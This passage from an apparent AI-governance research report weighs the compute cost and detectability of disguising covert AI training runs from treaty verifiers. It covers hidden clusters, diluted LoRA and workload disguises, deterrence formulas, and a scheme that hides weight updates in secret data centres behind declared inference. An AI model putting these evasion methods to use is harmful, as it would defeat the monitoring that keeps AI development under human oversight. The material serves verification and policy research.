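The operator can avoid the delay by using more GPUs, but this can raise the risk of discovery. Parshall considers small hidden clusters that run only half the time so that their electricity use looks like that of an ordinary business. This halves their output, so the operator needs twice as many sites, and inspectors are more likely to find at least one.

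Delay also makes the result less valuable, because better chips and training methods keep appearing. Parshall uses a formula for the longest run worth starting,

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the terms are the annual growth rates of hardware price-performance, algorithmic efficiency and spending. Under a strict treaty, Parshall assumes increases of 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which give a limit of about 740 days. A run of 106 days is well within it. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the same 10,000 GPUs would take 289 days undisguised, about 560 days with a multiplier of 1.93 and more than 1,000 days with a multiplier of 3.67. At that size, the more expensive disguise would force the operator to find more GPUs or give up the run.

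### A standard way to report the cost

A fair measure would be the lowest compute multiplier among all known disguises that produce the same training result and keep the detection rate below a stated level at a stated false-alarm rate. Without the limit on detection, the disguise with the lowest multiplier might be one that never works. The false-alarm rate needs to be fixed because a verifier could otherwise make evasion appear to require more compute by flagging nearly everything.

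The detection and false-alarm rates should cover a whole monitoring period, such as a day or a month, because rates per window can be misleading when errors persist across windows. The disguised and ordinary runs should reach the same prediction error or the same test scores, with both tuned as well as possible. Researchers could then express lost flexibility as compute by measuring how much full fine-tuning it takes to match a model trained with diluted LoRA, much as Rahman's second factor converts a shortage of memory into compute. If diluted LoRA could not reach the required result at all, it would not qualify, however little compute it used.

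Kimpson and colleagues' results for the facility meter come closest to this standard, although the costs and detection rates come from separate experiments. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run:

| Highest acceptable detection rate | Cheapest disguise tested | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% within an hour | Varying work, second form (44%) | 1.81 |
| 90% within a day | Varying work, second form (87%) | 1.81 |
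| 50% within a day | None found | – |

Nobody has published enough data to fill in such a table for detectors that use a GPU's counters or supply current. Rahman and Tajdari don't report how much compute evasion takes, and Gargiulo and Kulp compare equal numbers of tokens rather than equal results. The value of cover work should be listed separately, because it depends on the operator's business and not on the detector.

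Some published measures meet part of this standard. Kimpson and colleagues plot the share of windows hidden against the strength of each disguise, at a fixed false-alarm rate and with the loss in throughput where they measured it. The plot leaves out the loss in learning, so it shows no penalty for varying the work. *flop around and find out llm training workload size* limits every disguise to twice the normal GPU-hours and reports how far it can distort the estimate. Rahman's quality-adjusted compute holds the training result fixed but doesn't include a detection rate. Parshall fixes the probability of finding a hidden network at 95%, but reports the verifier's workload, as the number of sites inspectors would have to visit. None of these measures gives the operator's compute cost at a fixed detection rate, false-alarm rate and training result.

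Any such figure would be an upper limit on the compute that evasion requires, since someone may find a disguise that uses less. Researchers who report one should therefore describe their search, including how many disguises they tried and whether they could study the detector. For the facility meter, one candidate that uses less compute is Meta's power-smoothing software, which would have a multiplier of at most about 1.03 if it defeated the tracker.

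## Whether a compute cost deters evasion

For an operator that weighs gains against costs, a hidden training run pays if

G > (M − 1)C + pS,

where G is what the model is worth beyond its ordinary cost, C is the cost of the run without a disguise, M is the compute multiplier, p is the chance that the verifier catches the run, and S is the penalty.

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 GPUs takes about 7 million GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, C is $14 million, and a disguise with a multiplier of 1.93 adds $13 million. Suppose the model is worth $500 million to the operator and the chance of detection is 30%. To deter the operator, the penalty has to exceed (500 − 13) / 0.3, or about $1.6 billion. The disguise's added cost lowers the required penalty by less than 3%. If there were no chance of detection, the multiplier would have to be about 37 to deter this operator, and the disguises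 that hid training best had multipliers between 1.5 and 3.7. An operator that can't get more GPUs has to train for longer instead, and the delay may hurt it more than the added expense.

The required penalty also depends on whether a caught operator keeps the model. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a paper on fraud in supply chains, works out both cases for a cheater that is indifferent to risk and cheats once. Applied to the example, where an operator that loses the model has also wasted the ordinary compute, this gives:

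| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the operator keeps the model | Penalty needed if it loses the model |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1.6 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 87% | $560 million | $46 million |

The 87% comes from Kimpson and colleagues, whose simulated meter caught that share of runs with this disguise within a day. At that rate, taking the model away cuts the necessary penalty by more than 90%. But a finished model is easy to copy, so the right-hand column applies only if the verifier stops the run before it produces anything useful.

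### Cheaters who fear exposure

Cryptographers have studied how far imperfect detection can deter cheating. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) looked at parties that distrust each other but want to compute a joint result from their private data. Earlier protocols mostly assumed either that everyone follows the rules but snoops, or that a dishonest party will cheat even if it gets caught, and protocols that protected against the second kind were slow. Aumann and Lindell's covert adversary is willing to cheat in any way but doesn't want to be caught. They thought this described many businesses and governments, which cannot risk the embarrassment.

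A protocol of this kind does not prevent cheating. It guarantees a deterrence factor, ε: if an attempt would succeed with probability q, the honest parties catch the cheater with probability at least εq. In one protocol, the first party prepares ℓ scrambled copies of the computation, and the second opens all but one, chosen at random, to inspect them. Someone who tampers with a single copy escapes only if that copy stays closed, which has a chance of 1/ℓ. Splitting each private input into m random shares guards against another form of cheating, and together they give

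ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m)).

Three copies and three shares give an ε of 0.5, and ten of each give about 0.9. Verifiers rely on the same principle when they re-run a random sample of declared work or keep audit schedules secret.

The analogy is weaker for physical signatures. Aumann and Lindell proved their guarantee for every computationally feasible way of cheating. The detection rates for hidden training are averages over only the disguises that researchers tried, so a verifier that used one of these rates as p in the deterrence formula would probably set p too high.

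### Operators that can pay and wait

No plausible penalty would deter some operators, and the covert-adversary model doesn't cover them. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage, or a group preparing a catastrophic attack, may accept a run that takes three times as long and may not mind exposure once the model exists.

The usual answer is to make the violation impossible through location checks, chip registries and remote shutdown. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which seven include a registry of chip locations and four include kill switches. They consider cutting the power to a whole monitored facility a reliable last resort. But whoever decides to cut it will need evidence to justify the decision. Shutdown therefore makes physical signatures more useful, because if they reveal a violation early in a run, the power can still be cut before the operator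 has the model. Shutdown also works only if the operator cannot disable the switch or keep inspectors away from it.

None of these measures works on chips that the verifier doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect further work to trace all but perhaps a million of the rest. The table combines their description of hidden sites with the GPU speed assumed in the example above.

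| Hidden site | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building | 3 days |
| 1,000 H100s | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days |
| 100 H100s | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 289 days |

One satellite-image classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW, the power of about 10,000 H100s, and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape notice if the operator actively conceals the site. An operator with a hidden site doesn't need to fake the physical signatures of its computation, so it avoids the extra compute that faking takes. Monitoring known GPUs still forces it to obtain and hide a second set, which is expensive and which intelligence agencies could find.

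### A delay measured in months

Better algorithms and training data steadily reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, progress cancels a multiplier of M after

t = ln M / ln r years.

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimated r at about 10, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. The evidence is limited, and the error bars of the underlying studies range from about 1.1 to 300. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a LessWrong essay revised the same month, lists three estimates of roughly 3 to 4.

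Patel and Han (2026) got a lower figure by experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose by a factor of 44 in six years, or about 1.9 per year.

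| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Delay at M = 1.93 | Delay at M = 3.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Parshall's assumption under a strict treaty | 19 months | 38 months |
| 1.9 times | Patel and Han's small models | 12 months | 25 months |
| 3 times | Low end of the three collected estimates | 7 months | 14 months |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 3 months | 7 months |
| 50 times | Top of Epoch AI's range | 2 months | 4 months |

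A covert operator may not benefit from the full rate of algorithmic progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his made-up example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. A treaty that also restricted research would slow progress further.

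However, progress may have sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the error of OpenAI's models in predicting text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power at once. The error depends on compute as well as on algorithms, so the acceleration does not directly give a new value of r.

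The multiplier applies to every run, so an operator that has to hide stays about the same number of months behind one that doesn't, as long as r is steady. That lag could be useful if safety researchers need the time. A fixed FLOP limit, however, becomes less effective every year. By Epoch AI's best guess, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take 10²³ in a year, and a site with 1,000 H100s could then do what takes 10,000 today. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Monitoring of known chips stays effective longer because the verifier checks each one individually.

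### Training that consists mostly of inference

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and weight updates make the successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts is inference and can take most of the compute.

This stage now accounts for a large part of what models can do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, predicted text about equally well after their first stage of training but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that openly released reasoning models improved about half as fast as the best of them even when the quality of the first stage stayed the same.

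A training detector could therefore find little under a rule that permits inference. Clymer, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, describes a developer that uses 95% of its compute, all under verification, to generate attempts, and the other 5%, in secret data centres, to compute the weight updates. A signature detector at the declared site would correctly report inference. The multiplier would be close to 1, since the developer needs that inference for training anyway. If the developer has 10,000 GPUs, only 500 are secret, well below the size of data centre that satellites reliably find.

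The scheme still has weak points. The declared GPUs need the latest version of the secret model, their results have to reach the secret site, and their outputs don't come from the model the operator declared. Clymer proposes three measures that target these weak points, and thinks any one would probably be enough against current algorithms.

| Measure | What Clymer thinks it must achieve | State of the art |
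|---|---|---|
| Accounting for the compute or memory of declared GPUs | Explain more than 95% | Energy readings leave up to 5.9% of an A100's capacity unexplained under favourable assumptions, and up to 116% with only a format check |
| Memory wipes | One every few minutes | An estimated 43 minutes for one GB200 compute tray, without its disks |
| Re-running outputs | Leave less than 0.01% of output traffic unverified | About 1% in the prototypes Clymer considered |

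Clymer first called it an open question whether anyone could put these measures in place quickly. In a later note, he wrote that it was feasible and that he expected prototypes of some measures within months. His guess that the measures would gain at least a year does not cover a period when AI systems themselves are rapidly inventing new training methods.

Lawmakers could define generating attempts as training, which would make the declared 95% illegal too. But a power reading can't show what inference is for. Re-running the outputs on the declared model can at least show that some other model produced them.

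### Layers that fail together

Baker and colleagues describe six approaches to verification, each of which could in principle check compliance alone. Physical signatures belong to the third.

| Approach | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The most detailed view of what a chip ran | One side may distrust the supplier |
| Network taps | Intercept the data that chips exchange, and can work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
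| Analog sensors, with re-running of declared work | Can work with existing chips | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for trusted computers to do the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Nearly ready to use | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | A state may be able to act alone | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

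A network tap could detect new model weights arriving at a declared site, which a current probe would miss. A whistleblower could reveal the purpose of a workload or the address of a secret data centre.

Adding verification layers helps only where the operator would otherwise go undetected. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared work is genuine, confirming that it obeys the rules, accounting for all computation in known data centres, and ruling out hidden ones. If a verifier would catch 99% of violations in known data centres but only 30% of hidden sites, a rational operator builds a hidden site and faces a 30% risk of being caught. They also note that small violations of several kinds can add up, for instance some unaccounted compute in declared data centres and some in secret ones, which is the form Clymer's example takes.

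Layers also have to fail for different reasons. Three layers that each catch half of all violations together catch 87.5% if their errors are independent, but only 50% if they all miss the same ones. A hidden site defeats chip features, taps and sensors together, and a state that intimidates its engineers weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. Diluted or white-box LoRA produced the lowest detection rates for both the GPU's own counters and the classifier that used supply current, so combining those two instruments may add less than their separate results suggest.

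Baker and colleagues expect that operators could currently get around the three technical approaches, and that fixing the weaknesses will take substantial research. Until that research is done, a treaty would rely heavily on people and intelligence agencies, with physical measurements as supporting evidence.

### Investigating the alarms

Adding layers can also increase false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are forbidden, and two independent tests each catch 90% of the forbidden jobs and wrongly flag 3% of the permitted ones.

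| Rule | Forbidden jobs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate if either test flags a job | 99 | 585 |
| Investigate if both tests flag it | 81 | 9 |

A verifier could run the less intrusive test on every job and the more intrusive one only on the 387 jobs the first flags. This gives the second row's results with far less intrusion, except that it misses 18 forbidden jobs.

False alarms weaken deterrence and take up inspectors' time. If a verifier punishes honest operators with probability f, cheating raises the expected penalty by only (p − f)S. If the verifier instead dismisses most alarms as faults, a cheating operator can blame a fault too. *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission against Rational Adversaries* (2020) points out that work on covert adversaries did not consider what happens after detection. A later version of the model, described in *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving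 Computing* (2023), lets the honest parties produce a certificate that proves to any outsider which party cheated, without exposing the honest parties' private data. An unusual recording of electrical current proves much less, because undeclared but harmless work could have caused it.

The parties would therefore need to agree in advance on what follows an alarm, perhaps a second measurement, then a supervised re-run of the declared work, then an inspection. Baker and colleagues note that a guilty party might refuse to cooperate, and that an agreement could treat refusal itself as a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation practice suggests. The verifier could then impose a penalty without having to prove that training took place.
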